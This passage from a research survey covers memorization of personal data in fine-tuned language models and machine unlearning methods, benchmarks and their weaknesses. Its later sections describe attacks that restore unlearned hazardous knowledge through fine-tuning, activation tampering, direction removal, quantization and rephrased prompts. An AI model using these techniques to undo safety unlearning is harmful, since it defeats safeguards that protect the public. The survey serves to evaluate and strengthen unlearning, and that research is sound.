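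Given only a name, the medical model included the right email address among its 50 candidates 15.9 percent of the time, up from 7.9 percent before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the rate from 11.1 to 15.7 percent for cities and from zero to 0.2 percent for birth dates. If the attacker also had the rest of the person's record, with the personal details removed, the fine-tuned model's rates rose to 22.6 percent for cities and 2.6 percent for birth dates. An attacker would still have to work out which candidate was right.

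Model size made a clear difference for email addresses. Furukawa and Oprea put a summary of a person's symptoms in the prompt and counted how often the right address was among the top five candidates. Fine-tuning changed that rate by −0.6 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, +4.8 for the 7-billion version and +13.8 for the 14-billion version. Szep and colleagues saw no such regular increase with size in the hospital data.

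### Why the studies disagree about repetition

Furukawa and Oprea point out that studies that find a strong effect usually include items with up to 100 copies, while the items in their study had fewer than ten. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the experiment by Noor and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B went from 0 to 64 percent between one copy and ten. But Gemma 3 1B barely changed over the same range, so a study of that model with few copies would also have found no effect.

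The kind of repetition probably matters more. Noor and colleagues repeated the same short passage exactly and then prompted the model with the passage's opening words, which measures verbatim memorization. In the medical and legal conversations, a repeated address appeared in different contexts, and the test prompt used new wording. To succeed, the model had to link the address to the person, which is closer to factual memorization. More copies may strengthen the model's memory of an exact string much faster than its memory of that link.

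Recall also depends on whether the model has to predict the private detail during training. Fine-tuning for conversation usually trains the model to predict only the answers, not the user's text. The email addresses in the first study were the answers, while the hospital names appeared only in the input. This fits the OpenAI experiment with secret codes, in which later recall became reliable when the model had to predict the code. But the conversations in the third study did include personal details in the answers, and repetition still had no consistent effect, so this difference cannot explain all the results.

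Training settings can shift the results as much as the choice of model. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues used the settings that gave each model its best performance on ordinary tasks. Gemma 3 1B then revealed about 30 percent of the values that had appeared once and 94 percent of those that had appeared ten times, compared with 0 and 1 percent in the first set. For values that had appeared ten times, VaultGemma's rate rose from 0 to 96 percent. Szep and colleagues found that their model memorized names in document headers only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. A number of copies that looks safe in one training run may therefore be unsafe in another run of the same model.

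Common privacy scores do not reliably identify the details at risk either. Noor and colleagues tested whether such scores could separate the values a model revealed from those it had trained on but did not reveal. The best score averaged 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method designed to detect training data reached only 0.54, although in the second set of runs it had distinguished training examples from new ones almost perfectly for three of the four models. An organization that wants to know whether its fine-tuned model will reveal a particular phone number has to test that number directly.

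## How does unlearning change a trained model, and are rare facts easier to unlearn?

Ideally, unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. Exact unlearning achieves this by deleting the forget set and training a new model from scratch on the remaining data. Few developers can afford to repeat all of pretraining for every round of deletion requests. They also can't save up requests for long. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE* that European data protection law gives a company about 30 days to fulfil each one.

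Developers therefore turn to approximate methods, which change the existing weights at a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining.

### What each method minimizes

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, adjusting the parameters to make the forget set less probable. Most versions add a retain term and minimize

average log p(forget text) − average log p(retain text)

The log-probability in the first half of this formula can fall without limit, so training keeps lowering it after the model has lost the fact, which damages other knowledge that depends on the same parameters. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) saw models produce gibberish after only two passes through the forget set. One model answered a question about an invented author's career by repeating the word "running". A common variant replaces the retain term with a penalty for any change in the model's next-token probabilities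 on retain text.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. If p is the probability of a forget text and p₀ its probability in the original model, NPO minimizes

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The negative preference optimization (NPO) loss can't fall below zero. At first it pushes down the probability of the answer being unlearned as hard as gradient ascent does, but the push weakens as that probability falls. At the common setting of β = 0.1, the push on a 20-token answer drops to about a quarter of its initial strength once each token is, on average, 2.7 times less probable than before unlearning.

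Lee and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned one copy on BBC news articles published after the model's release, and a reference copy on the same collection without the articles to forget. The scores show how much the model's output overlaps with the true text, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Continuing forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
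|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Reference copy | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain term | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO + penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

The goal is to match the score of the reference copy, which is above zero because that copy guesses some of the words in articles it never saw. Without a retain term to protect the retained articles, gradient ascent and NPO both destroyed the model. With one, gradient ascent came close to the reference on questions about the forgotten articles, but it halved the score on the retained ones. NPO with a retain term almost stopped the model from copying the forgotten articles, but the model could still answer most of the questions about them that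 it could answer before.

Refusal training instead minimizes −log p("I don't know") on questions from the forget set, again with a retain term. This teaches the model a new response but may not change the stored fact. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, used it on small models trained on invented biographies. The models learned to say they didn't know, but when given the start of a biography, they still completed the detail they were meant to forget with at least 98 percent accuracy.

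Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead of its output. It minimizes

Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

over the tokens t of the forget text, where h(t) is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the input resembles the forget text. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from 57.6 to 28.7 percent, close to chance, but the MMLU score also fell, from 65.1 to 52.8 percent. Removing biology knowledge cut MMLU to 45.5 percent.

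Much of this damage seems avoidable. When the researchers removed the dominant directions, which many kinds of text share, from each update, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions still fell to 28.0 percent, but the MMLU score stayed at 64.1. These scores don't measure whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

Localized editing changes only the parts of the network that appear to supply a fact. As Staufer describes it, researchers trace which layers or neurons contribute to recalling the fact, then disable or modify them. Ronchetti tried a related edit that needs no training, only one calculation per weight matrix W:

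W′ = W − W·P_f·P_b

P_b removes the main directions of harmless text on the same subject from the incoming activations. P_f picks out the main directions of hazardous text from what is left, and the subtraction stops the layer from responding to them. Accuracy on matched harmless questions stayed at 99.6 percent or higher. But accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 41.1 to 39.1 percent for Gemma 3 4B, and from 38.4 to 31.5 percent for Granite 4.2 3B. Gemma kept most of its margin over guessing and Granite kept about half, so this edit protected neighbouring knowledge but left much of the target in place.

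### Removing one person's birthplace

Suppose Jitka Velhartová, the invented bookbinder, asks a developer to remove her birthplace from a model. The forget set could contain the sentence from her web page and the question "Where was Jitka Velhartová born?" with the answer "Brno". The retain set should contain related facts that the model needs to keep, such as other Czech artisans' birthplaces and the location of Brno. Maini and colleagues recommend retain text that is close in meaning to the forget set because unlearning does the most damage to closely related knowledge. In one of their experiments, a model's answers about other invented authors got much worse, those about real authors less so, and those about general facts hardly at all.

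After unlearning, the model may no longer answer "Brno" to that question, but a tester should also reword and reverse the question. The language of the question can matter too. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned facts in English and then passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when the same questions were in Hindi's own script. Velhartová should therefore have someone test the model in Czech.

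People can also infer an unlearned fact from related facts that the model retains. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model had unlearned that an architecture firm created Brookfield Place in Toronto. An evaluator could still infer this because the model continued to link the firm to a property company and that company to the building. Similarly, if a model can still name the Brno school that Velhartová attended at age six, its answer is a strong hint about her birthplace.

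*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that adding varied paraphrases to the forget set before unlearning made models forget faster and reduced the damage to their other abilities.

Even the ideal unlearned model might still guess "Brno" from her surname, just as often as a model that had never seen her page.

### How three benchmarks score success

TOFU tests this comparison with invented people. It consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions each. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all of them, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each question about a removed author, they calculated

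truth ratio = average of p(wrong answer)^(1/length) / p(reworded right answer)^(1/length)

The exponent corrects for the number of tokens in an answer. If the wrong answers average 0.2 per token and the right one gets 0.8, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the model still knows the fact. The researchers then compared the distribution of these ratios with that from a reference model trained without the removed authors, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and a value below 0.05 means that the two models' ratios differ significantly.

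None of the four methods tested passed when the task was to forget two authors, even though the test was easier to pass with only 40 questions, which are too few to reveal a small difference. When there were more authors to forget, some models passed, but by then they were unusable.

A better forget quality score can also be misleading. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove information about two authors from Llama 3.1 8B. Forget quality rose from −20.7 to −5.0 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is best, yet the model still gave some of the original answers word for word. The score improved because TOFU's formula uses reworded versions of the right answers. With the original wording, the score dropped to −31.

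One proposed measure does not depend on answers chosen in advance. The unlearned model and a reference model each generate 100 answers to every question, and the measure records how much less probable each model's answers are under the other model. Two reference models trained from different random starting points differ slightly, and that difference is a realistic target for unlearning. None of the five unlearning methods tested reached it, and gradient ascent moved models further from the reference the longer it ran.

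When asked about the profession of an invented author's father, the reference models made plausible guesses, such as dermatologist or videographer. Models unlearned by gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives", and another method produced a refusal that a model without the knowledge would be unlikely to give. Cho and colleagues, who tested image generators, warn that such odd behaviour can show an outsider what the developer tried to hide.

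TOFU's score for general usefulness combines nine measurements, some of which are probabilities that unlearning can raise without improving any answer. *TULIP* (2026) cites a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose score rose from 0.627 to 0.690 after unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit that runs several of these benchmarks, notes that TOFU tests models on the same questions they trained on, which may inflate the scores.

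MUSE tests unlearning on real text, from news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria. The model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. It should also keep its other knowledge, and the method should handle large forget sets and repeated removal requests. Unlearning that goes too far fails the third criterion, because a passage that has become far less probable than comparable text the model never saw can be identified as part of the forget set. On the news articles, plain gradient ascent came closest to the reference copy on this criterion, but it also ruined the model. General performance declined as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and it tended to decline further with each of four successive requests.

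The third benchmark covers facts that models learned in pretraining. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) contains 13,131 test prompts about 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia. Over half of the prompts try to get around unlearning, for example by reversing the question or asking the model to play a role. Another 11,379 prompts check closely related knowledge that should survive. In tests on Llama 3 and Phi-3, models that failed to answer a direct question often gave the fact in response to a fill-in-the-blank prompt or one of the prompts designed to get around unlearning. Removing many people at once could make a model collapse.

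RWKU has no reference model, since nobody can retrain Llama 3 without the text about a given celebrity. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that RWKU therefore measures how well a method suppresses knowledge, not whether the result matches a retrained model, and makes the same point about WMDP.

TOFU and MUSE do have reference models, but the knowledge to be removed comes from recent fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that in models that process both images and text, unlearning erased fine-tuned knowledge much faster than pretrained knowledge. Good scores on TOFU or MUSE may therefore overstate how well a method would work on a fact from pretraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tests real but less prominent subjects, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, to avoid both this problem and RWKU's focus on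 celebrities.

### Common facts are harder to remove

Maini and colleagues expected a person who appears in only a few documents to be easier to remove from a model than a president or a pop star. Krishnan and colleagues tested this in two experiments.

Researchers trained GPT-2-style models of 20 to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies, in which one group of people appeared ten times as often as another. They then used gradient ascent on questions about one group at a time. In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions about a person's employer fell below 20 percent for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequent group. Larger models showed the same effect of frequency. They also kept more knowledge that the questions didn't reveal, since their answers got worse while their ability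 to complete the biographies survived better.

The second experiment used real facts in OLMo 7B. The researchers counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the model's training data. They compared common and rare facts of three kinds: capitals, book authors, and a mixed set of Wikipedia-based questions. The median common fact appeared at least 100 times as often as the median rare one.

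For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot rare facts more thoroughly than common ones. With common facts, it sometimes stopped giving the right answer but kept more than 99 percent of its original performance at judging whether a proposed answer was true. The result held for both gradient ascent and a variant of NPO, although both methods were sensitive to their settings, and during tuning the model collapsed more often than it forgot successfully.

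These experiments provide little evidence about the rarest facts. The first trained for 100 passes through the data, so the model saw even the less frequent biographies many times. The "rare" books in the second appeared near their authors' names 101 to 152 times. Common and rare facts also differ in ways other than frequency. For example, China's capital is connected to far more of the other facts a model has learned than Aruba's is.

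The results in *GONE* (2026) are consistent with this. In Llama 3 8B, everyday commonsense relations were much harder to remove than specific facts from Wikidata. Gradient ascent and NPO had limited effect on them, and editing methods did somewhat better. These relations presumably appear more often in training text, but *GONE* did not measure their frequency.

### When rarity does not help

Frequency may matter mainly because it strengthens memorization. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that strongly memorized examples are typically harder to remove from image classifiers. Rare text can be strongly memorized too. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, for example, a small model reproduced a rare line of Japanese. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) cites a theoretical result that removing data unlike the rest of the training set can,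 in some settings, be harder than retraining.

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) offers evidence that knowledge about obscure subjects can survive unlearning. In its test, the model sees one fact about an unnamed subject and has to pick another fact about the same subject from a list. After unlearning, Qwen3 8B still wrote the names of popular subjects in its step-by-step reasoning in more than 74 percent of cases. For niche subjects, models never wrote the name but still chose correctly 60 to 90 percent of the time.

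Maharjan and Liu attribute the niche result to correlations between attributes. A model that had never read about a particular tennis player might also use these correlations to match one career detail with another. Without a retrained model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from memory.

The effect of unlearning also depends on the type of fact, and some private details are among those that remain most often. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), NPO cut Qwen3 8B's score on questions about names from 51.0 to 1.7 percent and on questions about literary genre from 52.6 to 3.8 percent. The highest remaining scores were for parents and family, at 31.0 percent, and for birth and origin, at 28.5 percent. Changing the unlearning method can even reverse which facts are easiest to remove. According to *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), facts with many links to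 other forgotten facts resisted one method, but they were the facts that gradient ascent with a penalty on changes removed most thoroughly.

Overall, the experiments suggest that a typical rare fact is easier to suppress than a common one, but they do not show that a developer can remove a detail that appeared only once or twice in the training data without leaving a trace in the model.

### The developer has to find the fact first

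All the methods above start from a forget set, but people who request removal rarely provide one. They can ask a search engine to remove particular web addresses, but a language model has no index linking its parameters to pages.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tested unlearning on songs and books. They tried to remove 50 works from each of six models by collecting matching training text with keyword search and running a variant of negative preference optimization (NPO) on that text. On average, the number of extractable passages fell by 21 percent for the targeted works and by 23 percent for other works. In OLMo 3 7B, the targeted works lost only 1 percent of their extractable passages. In Llama 3.1 8B, they lost 29 percent, but other works lost 51 percent.

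When the researchers supplied the exact passages used in the test, unlearning suppressed the requested works almost completely. Finding the right text was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it, because unlearning still weakened the models' knowledge of other works, and some models lost general abilities.

Famous works are difficult to find in training text because they appear in unexpected places. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" overlapped with at least 147 documents in one training collection, and copies also appeared in a computer program and a restaurant review. A private person may appear on only one page, which should make the search easier for a developer who has the training text. But a search for "Velhartová" would miss a page that uses her maiden name. Jin and colleagues note that the training text of most open-weight models is not available to outsiders.

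As a substitute, Jin and colleagues have the model generate text about the person and use it as the forget set. This is reasonable for celebrities, but a small model asked about an obscure bookbinder would probably invent most of the details. Unlearning would then target those inventions and leave her real birthplace in the model.

WikiMem could check whether the model has stored her birthplace, but only if the tester already knows it. To search a model for private facts about many people, a developer would first have to compile a list of those facts.

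## Does unlearned knowledge come back?

With most unlearning methods that researchers have tested, a little further training brings back much of the removed knowledge. Compressing the model can also bring it back. Some newer methods resist further training much better, but their developers have tested them against fewer kinds of attack.

Anyone can retrain or compress an open-weight model, so it matters whether unlearning has erased a fact from the weights or only suppressed it. A suppressed fact is still in the weights, but the model no longer gives it as an answer.

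### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give erasure a strict definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that the true year had been 1949, and that a developer trained a model on text with that date and then unlearned it. If unlearning erases the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, with Y for the true answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure:

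I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much unlearned knowledge remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They split the facts to be forgotten into two sets, T and V, and unlearn both. Then they fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. The facts are independent, so knowing T does not help in guessing V. If the model can now answer questions about V, that knowledge must still have been in the weights. Training on T seems to undo a general tendency to suppress such answers, so the model can answer questions about V again too.

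Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the birthplaces of 100 Czech bookbinders, including Jitka Velhartová. Someone then finds 80 of the birthplaces in a directory that omits her and trains the model on them. If the model can now name the right town for most of the other 20, it had kept those facts.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three kinds of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. T had 628 facts and V had 157. They unlearned with gradient ascent plus a retain term, with RMU, or by training on wrong answers. For the main results, they kept only versions that had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on the retain set. They measured

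recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method on all three kinds of facts. The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned because it does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70 percent on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 62 percent. The unlearned model would then have regained 81 percent of the original's margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing.

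Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, retraining still recovered the years in which events happened.

They also checked that the test could detect facts they knew to be present. They trained invented birthdays into the first half of a model's layers until it scored 98 percent, then applied unlearning to only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83 percent on the others.

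### Facts that did not return

For invented birthdays that the model had learned through ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35 percent after the other two methods. Guessing alone would give at least 25 percent, so those two methods seem to have left little or nothing to recover.

The researchers had at first reported that the unlearned birthdays did come back. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a forum post about the study, Roger explains that the original dataset gave some names two different birthdays. A reviewer's comment led the researchers to the error, and after they fixed it, the birthdays no longer came back. Roger therefore doubts tests that teach their facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does.

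The difference may arise because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easy to reverse. A commenter on the post suggested another possible reason, that the model stores each random birthday separately, so retraining on some cannot bring back the rest. Roger thought this less likely because the exact years of historical events are also nearly unrelated to one another, and those did come back.

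The commenter's explanation would matter for privacy, since most personal details are arbitrary too. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the network. The method suppressed any facts that return rather than erasing them, and it may have done the same to facts that don't return.

### Remembering or learning again

A recovery test is convincing only if the model could not have learned the answers during the test. Researchers can check this by putting a model that never saw the data through the same retraining. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays, trying several learning rates and keeping the best score, 31.2 percent. An unlearned model that scored well above that would have retained some knowledge of the birthdays after unlearning.

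No such model exists for facts from Llama 3's pretraining, so the conclusion there depends on the facts in T and V being independent. That assumption is easier to defend for the years of events than for questions about biology.

Some researchers instead retrain the model on the forgotten facts and measure how quickly it learns them. Fast relearning may mean that traces of the facts remained, or that the model has become good at learning facts of that kind. Nguyen and colleagues found that models that had memorized one set of random sequences learned an entirely new set much faster than the first. Relearning speed is therefore informative only when compared with how fast a similar model learns the same facts for the first time.

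Unlearned image classifiers have the same problem. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found that pictures from a forgotten class still formed a cluster inside these models. They could restore a model's ability to recognize the class by averaging its internal representations of a few such pictures, and sometimes one picture was enough. However, a network trained on many faces can often match photographs of a person it never saw in training. The recovery would therefore show that the model remembered a particular person only if a network that had never seen that person did worse.

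Another commenter on Roger's post raised a related objection about connected knowledge. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a gap so distinctive that the model could fill it in from a few examples. Roger replied that an attacker might be able to exploit such a gap too. The objection has little force for arbitrary facts, because a model can't work out Velhartová's birthplace from other people's birthplaces, however many it is given.

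### Recovery with related text

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight ways of unlearning hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B. They attacked each unlearned model with five kinds of prompts and six kinds of tampering, which means changing its weights or internal activations. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for five of the methods, in percent, and a score out of 100 for written answers in conversation:

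| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 78 |
| Gradient ascent + retain term | 25 | 27 | 67 | 13 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 76 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 12 |

Prompts recovered little, so a developer who tested only with prompts would have thought most of these methods worked. Fine-tuning was the most effective attack and could undo the unlearning within 16 steps. Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstood it, and the model trained with that method could barely write fluently.

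Some of this may be new learning, because the fine-tuning text included biology papers, some of them from the forget set. Tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, so the papers probably taught it little that it did not already know. But a model without that knowledge might have learned more from them, and Che and colleagues did not test such a model.

### Recovery without the missing facts

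Other experiments avoid this uncertainty by training the model only on text unrelated to the forgotten subject. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used RMU and another method, LLMU, to unlearn hazardous knowledge and then trained the models on unrelated data. Accuracy returned almost to its original level. Unrelated text cannot supply the answers, so the models must have kept them. Simply rewording the questions, or including five worked examples in the prompt, could also raise accuracy more than tenfold.

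*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, another forum post, describes an attack that needs no training. Removing a chosen direction from the model's internal activations raised accuracy on unlearned material for some unlearning methods, while removing random directions caused no significant recovery. Two methods showed no confirmed recovery in this test, though one of them, gradient ascent with a retain term, did badly against fine-tuning in the other studies.

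Quantization can restore knowledge even when nobody is trying to. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports this effect after experiments with several rounding techniques and levels of precision. *QUAIL* (2026) explains it with the size of the rounding steps. Rounding to N bits divides the range of the weights into 2ᴺ intervals of width

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2ᴺ

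and replaces every weight in an interval with the same value. Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1, and unlearning shifts a typical weight by 0.001. At 4 bits, the intervals are 0.125 wide, so the shift has a 0.8 percent chance of moving the weight into a different interval. After rounding, more than 99 percent of the weights in the unlearned model would equal those in a rounded copy of the original. At 8 bits, the chance is about 13 percent per weight, so more of the unlearning survives.

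This is strong evidence of suppression, because rounding adds no information about the forgotten text. It also matters in practice because many people compress small models. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* proposes using a larger learning rate so that the changes are big enough to survive rounding. Larger changes can also damage other knowledge, so the method restricts them to the weights that matter most for the forget set.

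Unlearning may also make an answer improbable without removing it. If the probability of "Brno" falls from 90 percent to 1 percent, the model will probably never give it under greedy decoding, but a user who samples 100 answers has a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The model could produce "Brno" from Velhartová's surname alone, so the answer suggests memory only if a model that never saw her page gives it less often.

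### Repairs that revive removed knowledge

A developer can also bring back unlearned knowledge by accident while repairing other damage. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, studied names and terms whose representations overlap inside a model, even when their meanings are not obviously related. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget a set of Wikidata entries. Its average score on those entries, judged by another language model on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.787 to 0.382. Its score on a group of overlapping terms about social groups, which they had not tried to remove, fell further, from 0.850 to 0.281.

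The researchers had chosen the entries for their overlap with those terms. Across all their experiments, unlearning entries chosen this way lowered the score on the other terms by an average of 0.331, compared with 0.052 for the same number of random entries. The researchers warn that someone could damage a model's knowledge of a subject by making ordinary-looking removal requests that never name it.

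Their repair method identifies which protected terms overlap with a request. After unlearning, it retrains the model on those terms while continuing to suppress the requested entries. It also removes the part of each update that would help the model recall the requested entries. In the experiment above, the protected terms recovered to 0.781, while the requested entries rose only from 0.382 to 0.460.

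The side effect was larger with NPO on a set of general facts. Unlearning had lowered the score on the requested entries from 0.830 to 0.294, and the repair raised it to 0.585. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the repair changed these scores by less than 0.08 in either direction, but unlearning had lowered them much less.

The repair taught the model about other subjects, so the answers that returned were probably still in its weights. But the scores don't show how many of them were remembered, because a fluent guess could earn half credit and the study had no comparison model that had never seen the entries. A developer who repairs a model after unlearning needs to test the forget set again.

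### Refusing without forgetting

In the October 2026 study that included the weight-editing method described earlier, Ronchetti also trained a small adapter to make hazardous text less probable. Before activations reach the adapter, the method removes the main directions found in activations for harmless text on the same subject, so that the adapter has little effect on harmless questions.

On Qwen3.5-4B, this cut compliance with hazardous requests from 17.9 to 1.5 percent, a reduction of 91 percent. The model still answered all the matching harmless questions. But its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 percent, a loss of about 5 percent of the original model's 24.3-point margin above chance.

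The model had therefore become much less likely to write hazardous answers but could still recognize them almost as well. Ronchetti suggests that lowering the probability of technical text made refusals the model had already learned more likely to appear. Results from SmolLM3-3B support this explanation, since that model had almost never refused before and the method did not make it refuse more. In the treated Qwen3.5-4B, placing one harmless question and answer before each request raised compliance from 1.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 37.4 percent for the original model.

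Of the four models, only Granite 4.2 3B lost much of its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, which fell from 38.4 to 28.1 percent. But its MMLU score fell from 52.4 to 32.3 percent, so the method damaged its general knowledge as well.

Ronchetti also reports that the method resists relearning. After 100 steps of training on new hazardous passages, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy had not risen from its unlearned level of about 48.2 percent. An adapter trained without the protection for harmless text went from 47.3 to 49.8 percent. He acknowledges that this test had little room to show recovery. Unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy by only about one point, and the margin of error on these questions is about two. The test also measured only multiple-choice accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the new refusals survived.

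### Unlearning that resists retraining

Xiao and colleagues have the best evidence that unlearning can survive retraining. Their May 2026 method builds on an analysis of how activations vary across the forget text. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and reflect patterns that many texts share, while many minor directions reflect details specific to individual texts. The researchers found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations along the dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90 percent of those changes but much less of the change along minor directions.

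Their approximate formula for this is

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·n)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 95 percent of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that the network responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights, which is only roughly true.

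The new method removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. It works best with two other techniques. The first, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers on the forget text toward being perpendicular to their original values. The second filters shared directions out of each update, which also protected general knowledge in the same team's RMU experiments.

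The researchers used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 100 passes through the retraining facts. The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the right answer on WMDP questions, in percent:

| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
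| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + filtering | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + filtering + minor directions | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The original model scored 57.6 percent on cybersecurity and 64.0 percent on biology. The full combination kept scores close to chance after retraining and barely affected general knowledge, with the MMLU score falling from 65.1 to 64.7 percent after cybersecurity unlearning. Deeb and Roger's figure of 88 percent therefore no longer describes the best methods, although it still fits gradient ascent and RMU fairly well.

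Most of the improvement came from filtering the updates. Adding the focus on minor directions to MLP Breaking without filtering lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining only from 55.8 to 52.0 percent. The researchers also tried replacing that focus with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. With filtering, this did better on cybersecurity (28.5 percent after retraining) but worse on biology (31.4 percent).

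These differences are uncertain because the held-out fifth of the questions included only about 41 on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so one question can shift a score by two or three points. The full combination also reduced the amount regained in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on all three sets of facts tested, but Qwen3 8B's cybersecurity score still rose from 29.0 to 36.4 percent after retraining.

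The gradient ascent result for biology shows why the choice of comparison model matters. After retraining, the unlearned model scored 69.0 percent, five points above the original. Retraining must have done more than restore lost knowledge, perhaps by making the model more confident in the multiple-choice format. Deeb and Roger controlled for this by also retraining the original model, whereas Xiao and colleagues compared their results with the original model without retraining.

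Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. The gradient ascent model's cybersecurity score recovered to 58.6 percent, but the full combination reached only 28.7 percent. Someone who had the original model would not need to attack the unlearned one, but the result shows that the method resists recovery even when the attacker has more help than usual. They leave quantization and adversarial prompts to future work.

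They argue that the method succeeds because minor directions differ so much from text to text that retraining on some facts gives no consistent signal for recovering others. This is close to the case that Deeb and Roger said their test might miss, in which a method hides each fact separately. The facts may be gone, or they may still be in the model in a form that this kind of retraining cannot recover.

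Looking inside the model might help decide between these possibilities. Hong, Yu and colleagues propose checking the parameters for traces of a concept as well as testing the model's answers, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies a two-layer network simple enough for researchers to read its stored knowledge directly. Nobody can yet read a model with billions of parameters this way, and Roger warns against relying on such inspections when developers have optimized their unlearning methods to pass them.

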